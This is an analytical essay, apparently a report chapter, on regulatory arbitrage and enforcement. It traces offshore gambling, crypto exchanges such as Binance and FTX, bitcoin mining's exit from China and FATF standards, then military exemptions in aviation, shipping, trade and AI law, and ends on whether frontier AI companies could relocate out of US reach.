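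The US Justice Department considered all online gambling illegal under the Wire Act, a 1961 law against taking certain bets over telephone lines and similar networks. In 1998 federal prosecutors charged 21 Americans connected with offshore sites. One of them, Jay Cohen, ran an Antigua-based betting site with 10,000 customers. He came home to fight the charge, lost, and received a 21-month prison sentence. Some of the others stayed abroad as fugitives.

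A Texas lawyer who heard about Cohen's case thought the United States was breaking a 1994 trade agreement on services, in which it had agreed to open its market in "other recreational services". Antigua hired the lawyer and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO panel decided that this commitment covered online gambling, although the United States had never intended it to and the first internet casino didn't open until 1995. On appeal, the WTO's judges accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it let some American companies take online bets on horse races.

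The United States kept its laws and instead withdrew the promise in 2007, which no WTO member had done before in response to a ruling. It settled with the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia by making commitments on other services, such as warehousing.

Antigua then asked to retaliate by suspending protection for $3.4 billion a year of American copyrights, patents and trademarks, almost three times the size of its economy. The United States put the lost trade at $500,000. The WTO's arbitrators estimated Antigua's yearly loss by two methods, at $304 million and $196 million. They reduced these figures to $164 million and $128 million because Antigua had also been losing business to competitors in its region. They counted only horse-race betting, about 11 percent of the total, which left $18 million and $14 million. Allowing for growth raised the figures to $23 million and $18 million, and the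 arbitrators rounded the average up to $21 million.

The WTO gave Antigua final permission to retaliate in 2013 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). By 2017 Antigua had not done so, though it put its accumulated losses at more than $200 million and said the United States had offered about $2 million (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). The US Trade Representative's page *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending. Antigua has good reason to hesitate before retaliating by selling pirated American films, because it earns more than half its income from tourism and a third of its tourists are American. It won the right under trade law to reach American gamblers, but it has no penalty available that would hurt the United States more than Antigua.

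The prosecutions seem to have moved the business between countries more than they reduced it. Americans were still the main customers five years after the first charges. Between 2001 and 2006, Antigua's share of its region's online gambling market fell by almost half as companies in neighboring countries gained market share.

### Blocking the money

American gamblers still had to get money to the sites, usually from an American bank. Card networks give each merchant a category code, so a bank can refuse every charge coded as gambling. Some banks were doing this by 2002. Gambling sites responded by disguising the charges or routing them through online payment companies.

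Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act at the end of September 2006, and the president signed it in October. The law made it a crime for a gambling business to accept most kinds of payment for an illegal online bet, and it required regulators to make banks and card networks block such payments. It created no new penalty for players.

PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its London-listed shares lost more than half their value in a day, and it stopped serving Americans once the law was signed. Two privately owned rivals, PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed and took over much of the American market. The law therefore drove out the companies that had shareholders and a public reputation to protect, and left their customers to companies more willing to take the risk.

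Those companies still needed banks to process their payments. On April 15, 2011, prosecutors in New York charged 11 people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and a third site, Absolute Poker. The prosecutors also seized the sites' web addresses and obtained orders against more than 75 bank accounts in 14 countries. According to the indictment, the companies had disguised gambling payments as purchases from fake online shops selling goods such as jewelry and golf balls. The indictment also alleged that when banks discovered this, the companies looked for small, struggling banks that would knowingly process the payments in return for investment.

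PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped offering real-money games to Americans within days of the U.S. charges. Full Tilt owed players worldwide about $390 million but held only about $60 million. Its regulator, on the Channel Island of Alderney, suspended its license in June, more than two months after the charges. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million, which included money to repay Full Tilt's foreign players.

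Smaller offshore sites kept serving Americans, and some began taking bitcoin, which has no category code for a bank to block. In 2022 the American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos, estimated that Americans were betting $338 billion a year on illegal casino and poker sites. That is much more than they lost, because a gambler who stakes the same $100 ten times counts as betting $1,000. The association also benefits when the problem looks large. Even so, offshore gambling survived the payment law and the prosecutions, although the biggest poker companies left.

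### Curaçao tightens and Malta shields

Curaçao, a Caribbean country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, began licensing online casinos in 1996 and for years left most of the licensing to a handful of private companies. Each held a master license and sold sublicenses to other operators, so a casino could advertise a Curaçao license even though no official had looked at it closely. A law that took effect in December 2024 requires every operator to get a license directly from the government's gambling authority, which checks the operator's owners and their money. Operators must also have some real presence on the island.

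The Netherlands had made gambling reform a condition of financial help to Curaçao during the pandemic, and foreign gamblers had little to do with the change. The condition gave the Netherlands leverage over Curaçao that the United States never had over Antigua. Some operators have since chosen licenses from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, whose ship registry is on the Paris black list.

Courts in Austria and Germany had ordered gambling companies with Maltese licenses to refund players' losses because the companies had no license in the players' own countries. EU members normally have to enforce one another's court judgments. In 2023, Malta passed Bill 55, which requires its courts to refuse enforcement if a judgment conflicts with the legality of gambling services that Malta has licensed. An Austrian player who wins a €50,000 refund may therefore be able to collect only from the company's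 assets outside Malta. The European Commission began proceedings against Malta over the law in June 2025.

EU countries have never harmonized their gambling rules, and each may restrict gambling to protect its own people. Malta argues that a license from one member state should be valid throughout the EU, but mutual recognition works badly when governments disagree about whether an activity should be legal at all.

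### An exchange without a headquarters

Changpeng Zhao started the crypto exchange Binance in China in 2017. It moved to Japan within months, as China was closing its exchanges. In 2018, after a warning from Japan's regulator, it announced plans to set up in Malta. In 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never licensed Binance. Zhao maintained that the company had no headquarters and didn't need one.

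Binance needed American customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* reports that more of Binance's customers came from the United States than from any other country. Large traders mattered most, because an exchange is useful only if somebody is ready to take the other side of a trade. In 2020, one Chicago firm accounted for 12 percent of the exchange's volume, according to Fortune (2023).

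To serve Americans, Binance had to register with the US Treasury, check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, but it did none of this. For years, people could trade after giving only an email address. Zhao knew that identity checks would drive some customers away, and he told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them. Its staff then phoned its most valuable American customers and encouraged them to submit information suggesting they lived elsewhere.

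Banks were among the first to restrain Binance. In June 2021 the British regulator warned that Binance had no permission to carry out regulated business in Britain, and in July Barclays and Santander stopped their British customers from sending it money. Binance also suspended deposits by euro bank transfer. In August it began requiring identification from all users, though those who hadn't provided it could keep trading until May 2022. Regulators in several countries were also putting pressure on Binance at the time, so the banks' influence on this change is hard to determine.

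American prosecutors had more leverage because they could threaten both the founder, Zhao, and the company's access to the US market. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He flew to Seattle anyway in November 2023, pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive. He later served four months in prison. An executive who stays away can avoid arrest, but he can't safely travel to the United States or to any country that might extradite him, and his company remains under threat.

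Under the settlement, Binance agreed to:

- give up $2.51 billion and pay a criminal fine of $1.81 billion, a total of $4.32 billion
- pay for an independent monitor for three years and improve its checks on money laundering and sanctions
- leave the United States completely and give the Treasury access to its books, records and systems for five years through a second monitor, terms reported by The Record

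Binance earned more than $1.6 billion from American users between 2017 and 2022 and paid a $4.3 billion penalty. A company that expected to gain $1.6 billion by breaking the law, and to pay $4.3 billion if caught, would expect to profit as long as it thought the chance of getting caught was below 37 percent. The real threshold was probably higher, because American traders also made the exchange more attractive to other users and Binance paid the penalty years later.

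Personal liability has since weakened somewhat, as President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. That December, Binance obtained three licenses in a special economic zone in Abu Dhabi, for its exchange, clearinghouse and brokerage (Fortune, 2025). According to Unlock Blockchain, the company still did not call Abu Dhabi its headquarters.

OKX, another of the largest exchanges, is based in the Seychelles and officially barred Americans. But its staff advised American customers on how to get around the ban with false information, FATF reports. OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million.

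### FTX and the limits of having a home

FTX, one of Binance's main rivals, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, attracted by a new law written for crypto companies, and registered a subsidiary there. The parent company of its international exchange was incorporated in Antigua. In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. FTX had been lending customer deposits to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned.

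The Bahamas suspended the subsidiary's registration and froze its assets that same week. It arrested Bankman-Fried in December and extradited him within days to the United States, where a court sentenced him in 2024 to 25 years in prison. The Bahamas responded faster than most flag states do, but the money was already gone. A license from a small country can make a business easier to punish without making it much safer to use. The Bahamian regulator oversaw one local company in a group of more than a hundred, and nearly all the people at risk lived elsewhere.

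### The miners leave China

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the record and earns new bitcoins. A mine needs cheap electricity, a modest internet connection and somewhere to put the machines, so it is far easier to move than an AI data center.

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks one province after another ordered mines to close. A national ban followed in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the computing power used for bitcoin:

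| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The American share of crypto mining more than doubled in four months, but much of that increase came from the fall in Chinese mining. If every Chinese machine had shut down and nothing else had changed, the American share would have risen from 17 to 31 percent. The worldwide total is better evidence of relocation. It fell by 38 percent in June 2021 and was back at about its earlier peak by the end of the year. Some of the recovery came from new machines that American companies had already ordered, but Chinese owners also shipped large numbers abroad. Many went to Kazakhstan, which was close and had cheap coal power, until the extra demand strained its grid and the government cut the miners off.

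China's measured share of crypto mining went from zero in August to 22 percent in September, but no one could have rebuilt that many mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers located miners by their internet addresses, using data from a few mining pools that covered only part of the world's activity. They thought miners had probably hidden behind foreign addresses all summer and then grown less careful. The August figure was therefore probably too low, and the later ones may be too. In October 2025 the industry data service Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14 percent.

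China banned cryptocurrency mining, which is hard to hide because it uses enormous amounts of electricity and runs day and night in buildings full of noisy machines. About half of the country's mining seems to have left or shut down for good within months, and a good part of the rest went underground. The episode is a poor guide to how companies respond to ordinary safety rules. A ban takes away the whole profit, so a miner will move even at great expense, but a rule that costs 2 percent of revenue might not have moved anyone.

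### FATF's rules and lists

If one country's crackdown pushes business into neighboring countries, the obvious remedy is for those countries to adopt the same rule. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its standards to 205 jurisdictions in all. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". It calls on members to take extra precautions or countermeasures against blacklisted countries.

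The lists work mainly through banks, which handle payments to a listed country more slowly and with more suspicion. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average. Malta spent a year on the grey list from 2021, and the United Arab Emirates spent almost two years on it from 2022. Both passed reforms to get off the list.

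FATF extended its standards to crypto in 2018 and 2019. Countries must either license or register the exchanges created on their territory and supervise them, or ban them. They must also apply the *Travel Rule*, which requires an exchange sending crypto to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient, as banks do with wire transfers. FATF (2026) graded countries' crypto rules as follows.

| Rating | April 2025 (138 countries) | April 2026 (149 countries) |
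|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 40 (29%) | 51 (34%) |
| Partially compliant | 68 (49%) | 64 (43%) |
| Non-compliant | 29 (21%) | 33 (22%) |

Seven years after FATF adopted the detailed rules, about two-thirds of the countries it had assessed still fell well short of them. One reason may be that only one of FATF's 40 recommendations covers crypto, so a country can fail that one and stay off both lists.

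The grades also concern what is in the law, which is easier to change than what officials do. In 2026, 83 percent of surveyed countries had passed Travel Rule legislation, up from 73 percent a year earlier (FATF 2026), but almost half of the countries with such a law had never acted on it. The survey also relies on governments' own answers, which are more favorable than assessors' findings. Of 130 governments, 73 percent said they required crypto companies to have a license or registration, while assessors judged that only 40 percent of the countries they examined did so satisfactorily. Aviation has the same gap between having rules and applying them, but ICAO has had 20 more years to narrow it through audits.

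The FATF standard leaves a gap in the supervision of offshore crypto companies. A country must license exchanges created there, but it may choose whether to license foreign ones that serve its residents. In 2025, 37 countries did so, and 39 did in 2026. If an exchange sets up in a country with weak rules and sells to people in countries that don't cover foreign firms, nobody supervises it properly, even though only its home country has failed to meet FATF's minimum.

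By 2026, 23 percent of surveyed governments prohibited crypto businesses in whole or in part, up from 11 percent in 2023. FATF allows such bans but warns that an unenforced ban carries serious risks of its own. China's experience with crypto mining suggests how hard enforcement can be.

### One license for Europe

The EU went further than FATF by adopting a single detailed law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). A license from any member state lets a company serve all 27, plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance ban in the EU* (2026). Companies without a license had to stop serving EU customers by July 1, 2026.

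A shared license gives companies a reason to look for the most accommodating regulator. Binance applied for one in Greece in January 2026, after also holding talks with Ireland and Latvia. In June, Reuters reported that Greece was going to refuse. Binance said the Greek regulator had found its application compliant, but Binance then withdrew it. The Defiant cites reports that regulators in those countries were worried about Binance's past penalties, corporate structure and attitude to risk. Its American conviction therefore seems to have counted against it in Europe, and its search for an easy regulator failed, at least in this case.

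It did not make Binance leave. In August, *Binance Is Reportedly Onboarding European Users* (Faridi, 2026) described reports that people in EU countries could still open new accounts. Binance relies on an exemption called *reverse solicitation*, which lets a foreign company serve Europeans who approach it entirely on their own initiative. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, and regulators in France, Germany and Greece are examining how Binance uses the exemption, according to *Kryptojätten i ny kontrovers* (Stenlund, 2026). The exemption is meant to be narrow, and it is hard to see how it could cover much of the European business of a company with 300 million customers. But 27 national authorities enforce the EU's single rulebook. ESMA told Euronews that enforcement was a matter for those authorities, and Binance said it was still working toward a license (*EU watchdogs question Binance over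 unlicensed European operations*, 2026).

### What governments could still reach

Payments remained the most useful point of control in both industries, because most customers start with ordinary money in a bank account. But offshore companies can get around payment controls when a local company is willing to help. In India, offshore exchanges take deposits through the national payment system and pay customers through exchanges registered there. Some offshore exchanges also pose as individual customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges. FATF therefore wants banks and licensed exchanges to help keep them out by finding and closing such accounts.

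India also used the app stores. In December 2023 it accused Binance and eight other foreign exchanges of operating illegally, and in January 2024 Apple and Google removed their apps from the Indian stores. Binance registered with the Indian authorities that year and paid a fine of about $2.25 million. The removal worked by making the service inconvenient for millions of ordinary users, though a determined trader could still have reached it easily through a browser or a disguised connection.

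Arrests are more effective than fines when a company has few assets in the country. In July 2006 American agents arrested the British head of the betting company BetOnSports while he was changing planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. The founder of PokerStars surrendered in 2020, almost nine years after his indictment. Such cases take a long time and depend on people wanting to visit the country or do business there, so this approach works much better for the United States than it would for Antigua.

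No one has reliably estimated how much crypto business escapes supervision. The largest companies have mostly ended up paying for licenses, monitors or fines, because a business needs banks and app stores to reach hundreds of millions of customers. Small companies can do without some of these, and some services have little or no company behind them. In *decentralized finance*, people trade through software that runs on a shared network, often with no obvious owner. Of the 142 governments that answered FATF's questions about decentralized finance in 2026, 44 said their rules covered such services, four required them to get a license or register, and two had ever licensed or registered one.

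## Military and national-security exemptions

Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from the rules they write, so an air force or navy can escape a costly rule without doing anything, unlike an offshore casino, which has to move its license or its servers. Aviation, shipping and trade treaties all contain such exemptions, and lawmakers have copied them into the newest AI laws.

### State aircraft and "due regard"

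Article 3 of the Chicago Convention exempts military, customs and police aircraft, which it calls *state aircraft*, so ICAO's safety standards don't bind them. Under Article 89, the Convention does not limit the freedom of action of affected countries during a war.

State aircraft also lose the Convention's benefits. They need special permission to fly over or land in another country, and other governments have no duty to recognize their certificates. An airline would therefore gain little by passing itself off as a military service.

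Governments keep one general duty under Article 3, which is to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft. Maluf-Mas (2025) interprets this as a duty to ensure that state aircraft do not endanger civil flights. But the phrase has no standard definition, as the reference page *Due Regard* points out, so each government has a lot of room to decide what is enough.

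ICAO's annexes require countries to regulate how their fighters intercept civil aircraft, according to an ICAO presentation on civil and military cooperation. Since 1981, the annexes have also required countries to coordinate dangerous activities, such as missile tests, with air traffic services early enough to warn pilots.

Huang (2009), in *Aviation Safety and ICAO*, describes two occasions when North Korea ignored the coordination rule. In 1998 part of a North Korean rocket fell into the sea near an air route with about 180 flights a day, and ICAO's members passed a resolution urging everyone to follow the rules. In 2006 North Korea fired several missiles across international air routes, again without warning. The president of ICAO's Council wrote to ask how North Korea was complying. It replied with a government statement that it would be "quite foolish" to give the United States and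 Japan advance notice, since it was technically still at war with the United States. The president wrote again, and Huang found no further reply in ICAO's records.

### Warships

SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, does not cover warships. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, exempts them too, but each government must ensure that its warships follow the treaty as far as is reasonable and practicable without impairing their operations. Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a similar exemption and duty.

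Warships also have *sovereign immunity*, which protects them from enforcement by other countries. A port inspector who can detain an unsafe cargo ship has no power to board a visiting destroyer, so most enforcement falls to the navy's own government. *Warships and noise regulation* (Papanicolopulu, 2011), a study of noise pollution from naval sonar, stresses that immunity does not stop a government from reducing the pollution its own warships cause.

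The international rules for preventing collisions apply to every vessel on the high seas, including warships, because a rule about which ship gives way works only if both ships follow it.

### Why the civil rules survived

Governments had practical reasons for exempting their armed forces. A fighter jet can't meet rules written for airliners, and a foreign inspector on a warship might learn about its weapons. An aircraft that broadcasts its position can reveal its mission. Few governments would join a treaty that let another country ground their air force.

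These exemptions did little economic damage because armed forces don't compete with airlines for passengers. A military transport without a nitrogen system in its fuel tanks takes no customers from an airline that had to install one. Therefore, the prisoner's dilemma that can lead countries to weaken their civil rules hardly arises.

The exemptions also left most of the safety benefit intact. Suppose 2 percent of flights are military, every flight starts with the same risk, and a new rule prevents 90 percent of accidents on the flights it covers. Exempting the military flights reduces the share of all accidents prevented from 90 percent to 88 percent. Exempting half of all flights would reduce it to 45 percent.

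Military flights are a small share of traffic in most busy airspace, and navies have far fewer ships than the merchant fleet of more than 100,000. Military aircraft have often flown in areas reserved for them, but the separation of military and civil traffic has never been complete, and growing traffic makes it harder to maintain. Since 1996, European countries have been moving toward sharing airspace and allocating it to civil or military users as needed.

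### Airliners shot down

In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean Air Lines 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. A Soviet veto kept the UN Security Council from acting, but ICAO's Council condemned the attack. In May 1984 ICAO's members agreed to add Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention. It bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, subject to countries' rights under the UN Charter, which include self-defense. A country may still intercept an intruder and order it to land, and the aircraft must obey.

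Several lawyers who helped draft the article thought it merely restated existing law. But Huang cites a study in which Augustin concluded that the older law had allowed a country to fire on a civil aircraft that ignored warnings and threatened important security interests, as long as the force was proportionate. If Augustin is right, governments accepted a new limit on what their forces could do. The amendment did not come into force until 1998.

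A ban on attacking airliners gives much less protection against attacks made by mistake. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iran Air A300 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In its report, ICAO blamed the disaster partly on poor coordination between military units in the Gulf and civil air traffic services there.

Governments can use the ban to hold one another responsible. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia under Article 3 *bis*, and in May 2025 ICAO's Council found that Russia had violated its obligations. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between members. Russia denied responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

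### A collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Civil aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position every second. The helicopter was not transmitting, partly because its equipment had failed, and its crew also had permission to fly without transmitting.

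In 2018 the FAA and the Pentagon agreed that certain military aircraft need not broadcast their positions, and Congress then wrote the exemption into law, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The broadcasts are mostly unencrypted, so anyone with a tracking app can follow them. Secrecy is a good reason to exempt a sensitive mission, but a much weaker reason to exempt a training flight beside a major airport.

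Senator Ted Cruz said that the position-sharing equipment would have saved all 67 lives. That is hard to say with confidence, because the Army's investigation found breakdowns in every layer of the system for keeping aircraft apart. The investigation still recommended that Army helicopters transmit their position around Washington and in the airspace of the busiest airports. It also recommended that they carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them, in heavily built-up areas.

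US accident investigators had recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The Senate passed a bill that would require it and end the military's broad exemption, while a competing House bill left more to the FAA and kept exemptions for military security. On November 17, 2026, negotiators announced a deal on the equipment. They had settled the requirement for civil aircraft but not the provisions for the military, according to Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

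### Following civil rules by choice

Armed forces sometimes adopt a civil standard even when no treaty requires it. The SOLAS treaty requires most large merchant ships to broadcast their position through a system called AIS, but warships are exempt, and the US Navy usually kept its transmitters off. In 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. The head of the Navy then told the fleet to transmit in heavily trafficked waters. Poor seamanship contributed more to both collisions than the missing signal did, but broadcasting revealed little in places where everyone could already see the Navy's ships.

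European defense ministries have gone further in harmonizing maintenance rules. Since 2008 they have written common airworthiness requirements for military aircraft, modeled on EASA's civil rules. Each country can choose whether to adopt them. Common rules make it easier for countries that fly the same type of aircraft to share repairs and spare parts, without revealing anything about their missions. Airlines want a single standard for the same reason.

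The Army's response to the Washington collision is a less clear case, because Congress was already threatening to end the Army's exemption. The Army set out to inspect the position-broadcasting settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters and said it was working to carry out the investigation's recommendations.

### An exception that grew

The exemptions for aircraft and ships apply to particular machines, but the WTO's exemption depends on why a member acts. Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to a listed subject, such as nuclear materials, trade in arms, or a war or other emergency in international relations.

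Governments can claim a security interest in almost any product. In 1975, for example, Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic industry to supply boots in wartime. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, governments used such claims sparingly for more than seven decades, but security-based trade restrictions have multiplied in recent years. *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes American tariffs and restrictions by Russia and the United Arab Emirates as a break with that restraint.

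The main legal dispute is over who decides whether a security claim is valid. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminum, including imports from allies, and argued that no WTO panel could review its reasons. In 2022 a panel held that it could review them (Alexander, 2023) and ruled against the tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, so the ruling never became binding.

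The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) asked members to adopt the US position that each government decides for itself whether its action meets the conditions of the security exception, and that a panel may only record that the government invoked it. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that the Biden administration had made a similar proposal but would have let other countries claim compensation for lost trade benefits, even if the measure was lawful. It is unclear whether the Trump administration accepts such claims.

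Naidu (2026) warns in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* that the American approach would put industrial policy beyond challenge for countries able to use it, and that most developing countries could not. If so, the exception would mostly benefit the powerful countries against which trade rules are hardest to enforce.

### The exemptions in AI law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates systems according to how they are used and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. Negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*.

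Recital 24, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes how the exemption should work when a system changes hands or has two uses. If an army lends its image-recognition system to the police for ordinary investigations, the police must make sure it complies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must also comply. But an army can modify a system sold to civilians and use it for defense without bringing that use under the law.

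National security work is harder to distinguish from ordinary policing than military aircraft are from civilian ones. An intelligence agency and a police force might use the same software to search the same messages for the same terrorist suspect. The AI Act would exempt the agency's use if its purpose was national security, but not the police force's if its purpose was public security. Verfassungsblog warns that this distinction will create legal uncertainty.

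The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights body separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that countries outside Europe can also join. Governments began signing it in September 2024. Under the text set out in the Council's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights. The treaty excludes national defense entirely, without these conditions.

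### One model for soldiers and civilians

Boeing designs fighters and airliners as different aircraft, so a safety rule can cover one without affecting the other. But an AI developer can sell the same general-purpose model to a hospital, a bank and an army. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its roughly three million military and civilian staff.

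Civil safety rules can carry over to the military through shared models, because an army that buys a model benefits from any tests the developer had to run before selling it to the public. The AI Act exempts only uses that are exclusively military, so a developer with a military customer still has to meet its duties on a product it sells to the public.

When the military and civilians use the same AI model, the government has a reason to weaken the civil rules. If its armed forces depend on the model, six months of safety testing delays them too, and the developer can present its own costs as a threat to national security. An airline can't make that argument about a cockpit voice recorder. A developer could also train a separate model for military use only, which the AI Act would not cover. Such a model would be easy to copy, and a thief could put it to civilian use without the safeguards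 that the law requires of public models.

Exemptions may also leave out a larger share of the danger in AI than in aviation. Some of the gravest risks from AI, such as help with cyberattacks or systems their operators can't control, depend on how capable the model is, regardless of who owns it. If armed forces and intelligence agencies run some of the most capable models, a civil rule could cover nearly all users and still miss much of that risk. Rival governments would know this and might doubt that strict civil rules showed real restraint.

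### The price of agreement

Supporters of civil AI rules can reply that a treaty with a military exemption is better than no treaty. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions in the Council of Europe's treaty as necessary to satisfy many nations. Aviation is the best evidence for this view, since flying became far safer under the Chicago Convention, which has always exempted military aircraft. Most people also encounter AI as patients, job applicants or customers, and a military exemption does not weaken the rules that protect them in those roles.

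The defense exemption was only partly a bargaining concession, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already excluded national defense from its work (European Commission, 2025), leaving negotiators little choice. They also made other concessions. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the negotiating documents and found that the treaty's level of protection had fallen during the talks.

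The argument is strong for harms in civilian life, such as those from a biased hiring system or an unreliable medical one, but much weaker for dangers that a military model could cause just as easily as a civilian one. To address those dangers, governments need some agreement that covers their armed forces.

### Geneva, November 2026

The AI Act's preamble justifies the military exemption partly on the grounds that public international law is better suited to regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The laws of war apply to any weapon, but no treaty specifically addresses *autonomous weapons*, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members.

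On November 21, 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, countries agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord by 2028. The agreement leaves open whether any new rules will be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting formal negotiations on a set of rules but did not get them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

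The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure were enough to force the cancellation of some formal meetings. ICAO, by contrast, can adopt standards without unanimity.

Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to consider negotiating in a different forum. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel landmines did this and had a treaty by 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025, five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

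## Where a government can take hold of AI

Whatever governments agree on internationally, each can enforce a rule only against something within its reach. Aviation regulators can act against aircraft on the runway, and port inspectors can act against ships at the dock. With AI, the possible targets are the company, its staff, the chips it uses, the trained model and the customers, and some of these can move to another country far more easily than others.

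| Part of the business | How easily it moves | Which government can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | With a shareholder vote and some paperwork | The country of registration, and any country where the company has offices or money |
| Staff | One at a time, easily; by the thousand, slowly and in public | The country where they live |
| Chips and data centers | Slowly, because they need buildings and a great deal of power | The country where they stand, and the United States through export controls |
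| Trained model | In hours, as a computer file | The country where its holder is; in practice nobody, once it is public |
| Customers | Hardly at all | Their own government, through banks, app stores and local offices |

A company's legal home is the easiest part to change and probably matters least. Until 2022 a company needed every shareholder's approval to leave Delaware, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*. After a ruling reduced this to a simple majority, Tesla and SpaceX moved their registration to Texas. Such moves could hurt Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on registered companies. But Tesla's cars must still meet the same federal safety standards, and a rule about what happens in a data center would apply to its owner wherever the owner was registered.

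The magazine expects AI to make other businesses more mobile too. If AI agents do most of a company's work, that work can move between data centers as electricity prices and regulations change. The magazine presents this as a general trend and accepts that some work, such as laboratory science, will stay where the equipment and know-how are.

### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

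Companies that face a costly rule often threaten to leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a paper by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the developers of the most advanced models probably couldn't carry out this threat, because the president could use existing powers to stop them.

To escape American authority, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and technical secrets abroad. If it kept renting computers from American cloud providers, the government could still cut off its access. Export controls already cover advanced AI chips, and the president can tighten them without asking Congress. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the chip is going to the company's own building.

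A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company would almost certainly need such transactions to set up in another country. A court has ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood thinks the ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes, whereas a freeze is an outright restriction.

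The company could not escape by moving abroad either. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, and Redwood says a frontier company would have to move millions. That may be a little high for a single company, since Epoch AI, which tracks computing capacity, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. If the staff left the chips behind and took only their knowledge, they would have to find a chip supplier that did not depend on American equipment and a bank that did no business in America.

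Critics of this argument point out that the government already lets a good deal of AI hardware go abroad. American companies are building data centers in the Middle East, and the Trump administration has made a special effort to allow some chip sales to China. Redwood replies that those exports keep the profits, jobs and tax revenue in the United States, whereas losing a frontier company would bring the country almost nothing in return and would be hard to reverse.

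The claim about technical secrets is weaker. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Redwood says it would be illegal to take them abroad. But in November 2026, the Commerce Department formally removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The president could still use emergency powers, but the ordinary export rules no longer single out weights.

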